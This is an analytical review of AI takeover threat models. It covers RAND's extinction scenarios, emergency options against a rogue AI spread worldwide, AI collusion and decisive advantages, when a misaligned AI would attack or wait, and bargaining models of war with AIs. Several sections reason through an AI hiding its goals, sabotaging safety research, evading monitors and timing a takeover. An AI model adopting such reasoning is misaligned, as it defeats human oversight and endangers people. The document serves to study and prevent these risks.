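By planning which designs to mix in each test, the AI cuts twenty years of testing to a week and needs only ten tests. But this works only if the designs don't interfere with each other when mixed, and the AI still has to wait the week. If none of the designs worked, it would have to think of new ones and wait again.

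Building faster equipment would shorten the later rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a bacterium that responds to radio signals, which would let an AI direct an experiment without waiting for laboratory staff. However, a laboratory working at normal speed would have to make the first such bacterium. Suppose an AI's first improved laboratory takes six months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. However many it builds, the total time never reaches a year, and the first laboratory accounts for more than half of it. If each one takes 90 percent as long as the last, the total approaches five years.

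Over-engineering saves time when an AI knows what might go wrong. If it isn't sure whether a bridge will have to carry 10 tonnes or 50, it can build one that carries 100 and skip measuring the load. But a thicker bridge won't help if the metal reacts with something in the river that nobody has studied.

So thinking can greatly reduce the time an AI spends choosing experiments, interpreting them and correcting its designs. It can also reduce the number of rounds of experiments, though perhaps not to one. It does much less to speed up a chemical reaction, the shipping of machine parts or the construction of a power station, unless the AI finds another way to get the same result. Yudkowsky and Soares's guess that an ASI could learn to design new forms of life in less than a week requires nearly all of these savings to be very large. The assumption that an ASI would need as many decades as people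 did is just as hard to defend.

An AI's intelligence might also grow much faster than its independence. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* argues that AIs could automate AI research without robots, because the work happens on computers and the main physical limit is computing power. An AI could therefore become superintelligent while still relying on people to maintain its hardware.

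### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025, three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether an AI could exterminate humanity. One of them, Michael Vermeer, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. They didn't estimate the probability of extinction or ask whether an AI would try to cause it.

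RAND researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). They couldn't determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction by disease was that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to find and kill them separately.

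The climate result came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. But industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people produce each year, could leave nowhere habitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat, although they were unsure how an AI would bring it about. It would have to run a chemical industry on that scale without monitors detecting it or anyone stopping it.

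They concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

1. the aim of causing extinction;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

The fourth requirement makes it dangerous for the AI to rush. In a scenario where drones spread a disease, the researchers expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now relies on would shut down, and the AI might stop working before it could reach the survivors.

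The study is good evidence that killing everyone would be hard, at least with tools people already understand. It is weaker evidence about an ASI that could invent new tools, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. The researchers also considered the three methods mostly one at a time, though they acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine them.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that once an AI had permanent control, it could take as long as it liked to cause extinction. It could build the robots it needed first, and it would no longer have to hide. If so, most of the obstacles RAND found would protect people only until they lost control. The objection doesn't show that an AI could gain control, but it does show that an AI could defeat humanity without meeting all four requirements, because it wouldn't need to want anyone dead and could keep people working.

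### Stopping an AI that has already spread

If a rogue AI had copied itself around the world, cutting the power to one building wouldn't stop it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) looks at emergency measures that could reach worldwide and that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone.

| Option | What it would do | Cost to people | Likely effectiveness |
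|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Damage electronics and power grids by detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth | Enormous damage to infrastructure, and a risk of nuclear war | Very uncertain |
| Internet shutdown | Stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and other essential services | Probably incomplete; wouldn't remove the AI |
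| "Digital vermin" | Spread through computers and use up processing power the AI needs | Could be hard to remove afterwards | Speculative |
| "Hunter/killer" AI | Find and delete the rogue AI's copies | People might lose control of it too | Speculative, but perhaps more promising |

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear detonation would be strong only over a limited area. Vermeer roughly calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 detonations. Even then, the walls of large data centres might protect the computers inside. The power grid might be easier to damage, but people need electricity too, and an AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover first. To other nuclear powers, the detonations would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack on them.

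One way to shut down the internet would be for the largest networks to stop exchanging the information they use to direct traffic to each other, but most of these networks are probably outside the United States. The US government might find it easier to shut down the 13 root servers that help computers turn website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run them are American. But many computers keep copies of this information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could avoid lookups by using the numerical addresses directly.

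People could also disconnect the internet's physical links. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of undersea cables might disrupt most traffic. But there are more than a thousand exchange points and 600 cables, as well as satellites and private connections. If people did isolate the AI's copies, they would still have to find and delete them without using the internet to organise the search.

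Vermeer thinks AI tools are relatively more promising, but a tool free enough to fight a rogue AI might also be too independent for people to control. The tool would have a clear advantage in computing power, because people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on machines it had broken into. That advantage would shrink if the rogue AI already controlled data centres.

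Vermeer expects none of these methods to be reliable and says that people need to plan together before a crisis and, above all, prevent one. But he assumes a very difficult case, in which the AI can already survive without human maintainers and people have therefore lost much of their leverage over it. He also excludes local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which he says would probably work better where people could identify the targets. His paper is therefore strong evidence against relying on a last-minute global off switch, but weaker evidence that many governments acting together would fail against an AI that still needed human labour.

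Planning ahead could make local measures more useful. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends investing in resilience now to reduce an AI's opportunities to attack, because it will be too late to start if regaining control becomes impossible. For example, if water companies could operate their pumps by hand, an internet shutdown would do less harm, so a government might be more willing to order one.

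### Agreeing to do it

Mowshowitz thinks people wouldn't agree to shut down a rogue ASI. Even if they agreed, he expects they would fail, because they would have to find and shut down each copy while the ASI made more.

People might also take a while to learn what they were fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which players advised the American president during a global cyberattack. According to RAND's full account, the players learned only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were still spreading. Nobody knew the agents' goals. A week might be short for a government investigation, but it could be long enough for an ASI to make many copies of itself.

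Officials might not know when to act. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* says there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also says containment may not work if an AI gains significant resources before anyone notices.

Companies have sometimes withdrawn their AI systems quickly. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of releasing it, after users got it to post racist messages. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT too flattering.

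These cases are evidence that companies sometimes switch off commercial AI systems that misbehave, but they are a poor guide to Mowshowitz's scenario. Each company stopped its own systems, on machines it controlled, and could restart them when it chose. It didn't need permission from a rival or a foreign government, and no superintelligence was trying to change its mind. A closer test would be whether several countries could stop an AI that had spread to machines none of them fully controlled, while some of those machines were still doing useful work.

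Countries could make such a decision easier by negotiating before any ASI exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while keeping current, safe uses. Yudkowsky and Soares want monitoring under such a treaty to cover most of the world's high-performance AI chips. That monitoring would also give governments a list of places to disconnect in an emergency. An AI could still use ordinary computers or unmonitored chips, though probably less efficiently.

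### Fewer people to persuade

Automation would gradually weaken people's leverage. A Scientific American article cites "lights-out" factories, which can run without people on the production line, as a sign that AI-guided machines might one day build and repair almost anything. But such a factory can still depend on people to deliver materials, maintain its power supply and replace its robots. To meet Cotra's definition, machines would have to do all of this and build more factories.

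In early 2026, machines were far from being able to maintain power grids and data centres without people. A Fortune commentary treats this maintenance as work for skilled tradespeople, and presents AI-guided machines mainly as a way to help them. It also notes that more than 45 percent of American infrastructure is in poor or mediocre condition. If people already struggle to maintain these systems, an AI that suddenly had to do it alone would face a large backlog of repairs.

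The number of workers an AI needs could matter long before it falls to zero. An AI that relied on ten million people would have trouble controlling them all, and a strike or a government order might stop enough of them to cause serious damage. If it relied on only a thousand, it might pay, deceive or threaten each one. But the last workers it needed might have great power over it, though only if they knew this and could act together.

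It also matters who controls the machines, since a robot that repairs a power station helps people as long as it obeys them. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines AIs working with unsuspecting people to manufacture large numbers of robots with hidden ways for the AIs to take control. Each new robot would bring the AIs closer to self-sufficiency while looking like ordinary economic progress. People would keep some leverage even in a highly automated power station if it had switches they could reach and operate by hand, without going through a computer.

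### When survivors would matter

When people give a probability of "doom" from AI, some mean literal extinction and others include less complete disasters, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). If people survived in remote places, humanity would not be extinct. But RAND's researchers warn that even if enough people survived to revive the species, a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

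Humanity could lose control even if some people survived. Mowshowitz argues that if a superintelligent AI controlled the world and let 1 percent of people live out their lives in caves, bunkers or comfortable retirement, humanity would still have lost its future. Surviving on a distant island wouldn't give people a way to take back the world's factories and armies.

An AI that attacks before it can maintain itself could kill most people and still lose. Suppose it starts a pandemic that 800,000 people survive, and its power stations then fail for lack of repairs. This would be the worst disaster in human history, but the survivors would control humanity's future. If robots kept the power stations running, the same 800,000 people would still be alive, but the AI would control their future.

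## Rival AIs, early attempts and the choice to fight

An AI that attacked before machines could maintain its power stations might destroy itself along with its victims. It could avoid that by waiting, but it might not have time if its makers planned to replace it. Other capable AIs might also exist, and they could help it, oppose it or launch their own attacks. An AI's chance of winning therefore depends on which AIs fight, on whose side, and when.

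### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage by how many AIs have to act, whether they cooperate, and how close together in time they act.

An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. *Could a company overpower nations* imagines Anthropic's AI, Claude, getting so far ahead that every other AI is useless against it, and people have to rely on Claude itself for protection from it. The post warns about what the company might do, but people would be just as exposed if the AI acted for itself. Carlsmith thinks people can prevent a unilateral advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no AI could win alone.

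Several AIs have a coordination advantage if they can work together and could take over by doing so. For example, one AI might fly a country's military drones while another guards the army's computer networks. Neither could seize the country alone, but the second could let the first into the networks. People could deny the AIs private ways to communicate, or replace the second AI with simpler software that has no goals and couldn't join a plot.

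AIs might also overwhelm people without agreeing to act together. Carlsmith calls this a short-term correlation advantage if the AIs have to act at roughly the same time. Suppose three AIs in different countries each notice that a war has distracted governments, and all three escape in the same week. People might have been able to deal with any one of them alone. Blocking communication wouldn't help, because the AIs aren't communicating, so Carlsmith considers this harder to prevent than a coordination advantage. People would need enough spare capacity to handle several escapes at once.

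With a long-term correlation advantage, the attempts can happen over a longer period. Over ten years, one AI after another might secretly take control of the company it works for, until people control very little. The longer gaps make these attempts easier to prevent than simultaneous ones.

Using some AIs to restrain another can give them enough power to defeat humanity if they all cooperate. If the only way to stop a superintelligent AI from hacking networks is to have other superintelligent AIs defend them, people depend on the defenders not to join the attacker. Carlsmith points out that some groups of people may already have this kind of collective power. An army could often seize its own country if every soldier agreed, but soldiers have families, rivalries and trouble keeping secrets. These obstacles might be much smaller for AIs.

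It isn't always obvious how many AIs there are. Carlsmith counts copies as a single agent if they share an origin and work towards the same outcome for the world. Copies that each cared only about their own survival would be separate agents. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies could therefore be one agent or hundreds of millions, depending on what they wanted.

### Would other AIs defend people?

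Mowshowitz's plan for a takeover depended on stopping other ASIs from existing. According to *The Polarity Problem*, a single AI is likely to become dominant if it gains power quickly compared with the time before a second one appears. An AI that needed two years to become unstoppable would face rivals if other companies were six months behind.

Kraus thinks that there could easily be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a full superintelligence emerges, and that they might help people resist it. Continuations' *A Dark Forest of ASIs* compares this to nuclear deterrence, because an ASI that tried to dominate the world would risk destruction by other ASIs. But deterrence might protect the AIs from each other without protecting people. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war for decades while both sent troops into weaker countries.

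Yudkowsky and Soares think the other AIs would collude. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they picture a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who exposes a plot, which works until the sociopaths can take the chest.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* explains how AIs might trust one another. Two AIs could inspect each other's minds for signs of dishonesty, or build a new AI together to represent them both. People couldn't safely join such a deal, because they wouldn't be able to tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

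Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) doubts that it would work so neatly. An AI's values might not be written as an explicit formula, and an AI could show its partner fake code. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to read. That might solve the problem for an ASI with plenty of time and privacy, but it would be difficult for AIs that people were watching closely.

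Rival AIs could save humanity only if at least some of them were capable enough to matter, noticed the takeover attempt in time, preferred stopping it to joining it, and left people in control afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume either that one AI outpaces all the others, or that the others can't or won't help people enough to defeat it. They think a single dominant AI is plausible but hard to predict. Kraus replies that making AIs loyal might be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and that even imperfect loyalty might be enough to prevent widespread collusion.

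Imperfect loyalty among AIs could help humanity a great deal, because a single informer might be enough to expose a plot. If ten AIs knew about it and each had a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that none of them told would be only 35 percent. But this assumes that they decide independently. In Astral Codex Ten's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, Daniel Kokotajlo expects perhaps three to ten companies to train the leading AIs, and all the copies of each company's model to have similar values. With three companies, there might be only three independent decisions, in which case the chance of silence would be 73 percent, however many copies there were.

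An AI wouldn't have to be loyal to people to oppose another AI's takeover, because if the two wanted different things, each could lose almost everything to the other. Astral Codex Ten compares people dealing with rival AIs to Native Americans, who sometimes gained from conflicts between European powers. But native leaders who were losing a civil war often invited the British in, and their opponents then had to turn to the French. Eventually Europeans controlled the whole country. People who relied on one AI to defeat another could end up like Cortés's allies if the winner kept the weapons and factories they gave it.

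### When an AI would attack

A patient AI would wait until it was likely to win. If every AI did this, most takeover attempts would succeed, even if AIs spent most of their history too weak to win. Astral Codex Ten expects people to start out powerful compared with AIs and then lose ground as AIs take over more of the economy and perhaps the military. For a while, people could do enough damage to make fighting a bad choice for the AIs, so an AI that could wait would usually do better to attack later.

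But waiting is risky if people might replace the AI or discover its goals. Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of winning now and would have a 90 percent chance later, but has only a 10 percent chance of lasting that long. Waiting gives it a 9 percent chance of winning (0.1 × 0.9), less than half its chance if it attacks now. Leaving aside the value of not fighting, it should wait only if its chance of lasting is above about 22 percent.

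Progress in safety could provoke a misaligned AI to attack. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that misaligned AIs would be under the most pressure to act just before people obtained a superintelligence that was on their side, because the AIs would not get another chance. An AI in that position might attack even with poor odds.

An AI that expects to be replaced might also have better options than a gamble. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a fictional AI called CoCo-Q that wants power but knows it couldn't take over even the company that made it. It never attempts a takeover, and instead mostly does its work while occasionally sabotaging research that might reveal its goals.

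CoCo-Q might wait in the hope that a later AI would achieve its goals. In the example above, suppose the replacement has a 50 percent chance of sharing the first AI's goals and would also have a 90 percent chance of winning. If CoCo-Q waits, its goals then have a 9 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 90 = 49.5 percent chance of being achieved, which is much better than 20 percent. But this reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that cares only about itself. Redwood Research also thinks that two misaligned AIs might well have different goals, especially if people deliberately changed how they trained the second one.

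People could offer the first AI a reward for admitting what it wants and helping to make later AIs safe. If the AI had a 20 percent chance of winning a conflict, it would prefer a guaranteed reward worth more than 20 percent of what it would gain from winning. If it thought there was only a 50 percent chance that people would keep their promise, the reward would have to be worth more than 40 percent. An AI like CoCo-Q, whose chance of winning might be less than 1 percent, would accept a much smaller reward.

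AIs can't enforce contracts, because they aren't legal persons. Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would hold the payment and spend it on the AI's behalf. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar offer, an amnesty in which an AI that turned itself in might get its own data centre with free electricity. Kokotajlo worries more about whether people would keep their promise than about whether AIs would cooperate. Neither offer would tempt an AI that was confident of taking over the world.

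If weak AIs attacked early while strong ones waited, people might defeat several of them and become too confident. Beating five AIs that each had a 20 percent chance of winning would be little evidence that people could beat an AI that had waited until its chance was 90 percent. The weak AIs' attempts would still be dangerous. If each had the same 20 percent chance and the results were independent, the chance that at least one of the five succeeded would be 67 percent.

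### What a failed attempt would do

A failed attempt might give people a chance to improve their defences, but an attempt could also prompt other AIs to join in while it was still under way. They might do so because they expected to share in a victory, or because people would watch them more closely if the first AI lost. Carlsmith points out that this could make separate AIs allies even if they had never communicated before the attack.

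If people survived a failed takeover, they could learn from it, as Carlsmith says of any failure short of catastrophe. He notes that people landed on the moon at the first attempt because they had practised in less dangerous situations that were similar enough to teach them what they needed to know. Whether a failed takeover would be as useful depends on how much the next AI resembles the one that failed.

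Yudkowsky and Soares are doubtful in *Will there be warning shots?*. They say after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA could identify probable causes, including worn insulation on a wire near a leaking coolant line. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, by contrast, its makers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

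Yudkowsky and Soares also expect any failed attempt to come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, because a superintelligence wouldn't make clumsy mistakes. People might then draw the wrong conclusion, perhaps that the AI misbehaved because it wasn't intelligent enough. But a superintelligence about to lose its last chance might also attack before it was ready, for the reason Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give. It could still fail, though it would probably make fewer mistakes than a weaker AI.

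An AI takeover attempt that nearly succeeded in secret might alarm people less than a weak one that closed petrol stations. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* compares two cyberattacks that didn't involve AI agents. In 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021, criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and the resulting shortages caused panic buying and led the White House to intervene.

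The post argues that a warning leads to restrictions on AI only if it meets several conditions, including that people blame AI for what happened, have time to respond, and turn against further development. The post finds it quite plausible that no warning will meet all of them. But it mostly considers people misusing AI in war, cyberattacks or pandemics, and leaves AIs acting on their own for later research. A failed takeover might meet some of these conditions more easily, because if investigators could prove that an AI had acted alone, it would be harder to blame a human criminal.

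Shocks sometimes produce a fast response. *Warning Shots* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Less than a year later, the US Congress passed a law that put billions of dollars into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. However, the United States was trying to build rockets faster, not to stop building them. After a failed AI takeover, a frightened government might similarly decide it needed a more powerful AI to protect itself.

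In 2026, several AI agents broke into companies' systems during tests. According to *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the legal research organisation LawAI, Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. At a discussion of such incidents, a LawAI director said the issue had gone from theoretical to urgent within weeks and called for mandatory reporting. So incidents far short of a takeover attempt can alarm people who already work on the problem, but it is harder to tell whether they make governments better prepared to stop an AI that tries to take control.

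### Why both sides might choose a war that hurts them both

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so a deal could leave both better off. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a model from the political scientist James Fearon to ask when people and AIs would fail to reach a deal.

Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share *d* of the resources and the winner takes the rest. An AI with probability *p* of winning expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and people expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so a peaceful division leaves an extra *d* for the two sides to share. If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, so any deal that gives the AI between 40 and 60 percent of the resources is at least as good for both sides as a war.

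In this model, humanity could lose even without a war. If the AI had a 98 percent chance of winning, people would expect only 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6 percent, from fighting. They might reasonably accept 2 percent instead and give up control of the future without fighting.

Even when a good deal exists, one side may be unable to trust the other to keep it. Goldstein thinks this is especially likely if AIs are quickly becoming more powerful. Suppose people have a 70 percent chance of winning now but will have only a 10 percent chance after the AI's next upgrade. There are two periods, each with resources worth 1, and whoever wins a war in the first period gets 80 percent of the resources in both periods. If people fight now, they can expect resources worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12.

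Even if the AI gave people everything in the first period, which is worth 1, it would have to leave them only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 after the upgrade to make fighting pointless. That adds up to 1.08, which is less than people could expect from attacking now. Both sides would be better off if the AI gave people 60 percent in each period, because people would get 1.2 and the AI would get 0.8 instead of the 0.48 it expects from a war. But nothing would force the AI to keep that promise after the upgrade. An AI that foresaw that people would attack for this reason might strike first.

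A smaller change in power might not cause a war. If people's chance of winning fell only from 70 to 60 percent, they would expect 0.48 from fighting in the second period. The AI could make peace as valuable to them as attacking immediately by giving them 64 percent in the first period. Goldstein therefore proposes limiting how quickly AIs improve and stopping them from improving themselves. One of his examples of the danger is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, before Iraq could build a bomb.

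Some compromises would themselves change the balance of power. An AI that agreed to let people install an off switch would be weaker in any later dispute, and so would people who let the AI improve itself a little.

Once a war began, both sides might still want to limit it, but they would have trouble agreeing on the limits. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Human enemies can limit a war by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons, and by sparing each other's civilians. An AI might have no civilians or cities for humans to spare, and its data centres might be inside human cities.

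Goldstein suggests creating some of these boundaries, perhaps by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. He also suggests making peace more valuable to them by giving them the right to own property and trade. These measures might make a war less likely but harder for people to win, because a hostile AI would have money and a refuge, like the one that allowed Cortés to recover.

### When nobody knows who would win

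Uncertainty about who would win doesn't by itself make war more likely. The two sides can still find a deal if they agree that the AI has a 50 percent chance of winning, or even if both are slightly overconfident. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, a deal is impossible only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent. A deal is therefore still possible if each side thinks it has a 60 percent chance, for a total of 120 percent, but they will fight if each thinks it has a 70 percent chance.

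Goldstein expects people and AIs to disagree widely about who would win. Nobody has fought such a war before, and it is hard to estimate the chance of victory from scores on tests of AI ability. The two sides might analyse the same evidence differently, and both might bluff. People who thought of AIs as obedient tools might see no reason to negotiate.

Both sides might find it easier to make a deal if they accept that they don't know who would win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals are good for everyone only while the future is uncertain. An AI that would be satisfied with a modest share might accept one rather than risk everything in a conflict it could lose. Once it was sure of winning, it would have much less reason to share.

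The main objection is that a true ASI might have nothing to gain from negotiating. Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, and says the model doesn't apply to conflicts as lopsided as people stepping on anthills. In the model, the benefit of peace is *d*, the share that fighting would destroy. If an ASI could defeat people with almost no damage, *d* would be close to zero. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about an imaginary city whose laws put mice in charge. They expect the humans there to end up with nearly all the power, because the mice can't enforce the laws.

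However, *d* could be large while an ASI still needed people to run its power stations, because a war might destroy the ASI too. The bargaining model is therefore most useful for the period before AIs can maintain themselves. Even then, an ASI whose plan depended on surprise might prefer to say nothing, because it couldn't prove its strength without giving the plan away. People might then go on overestimating their chances until it attacked.
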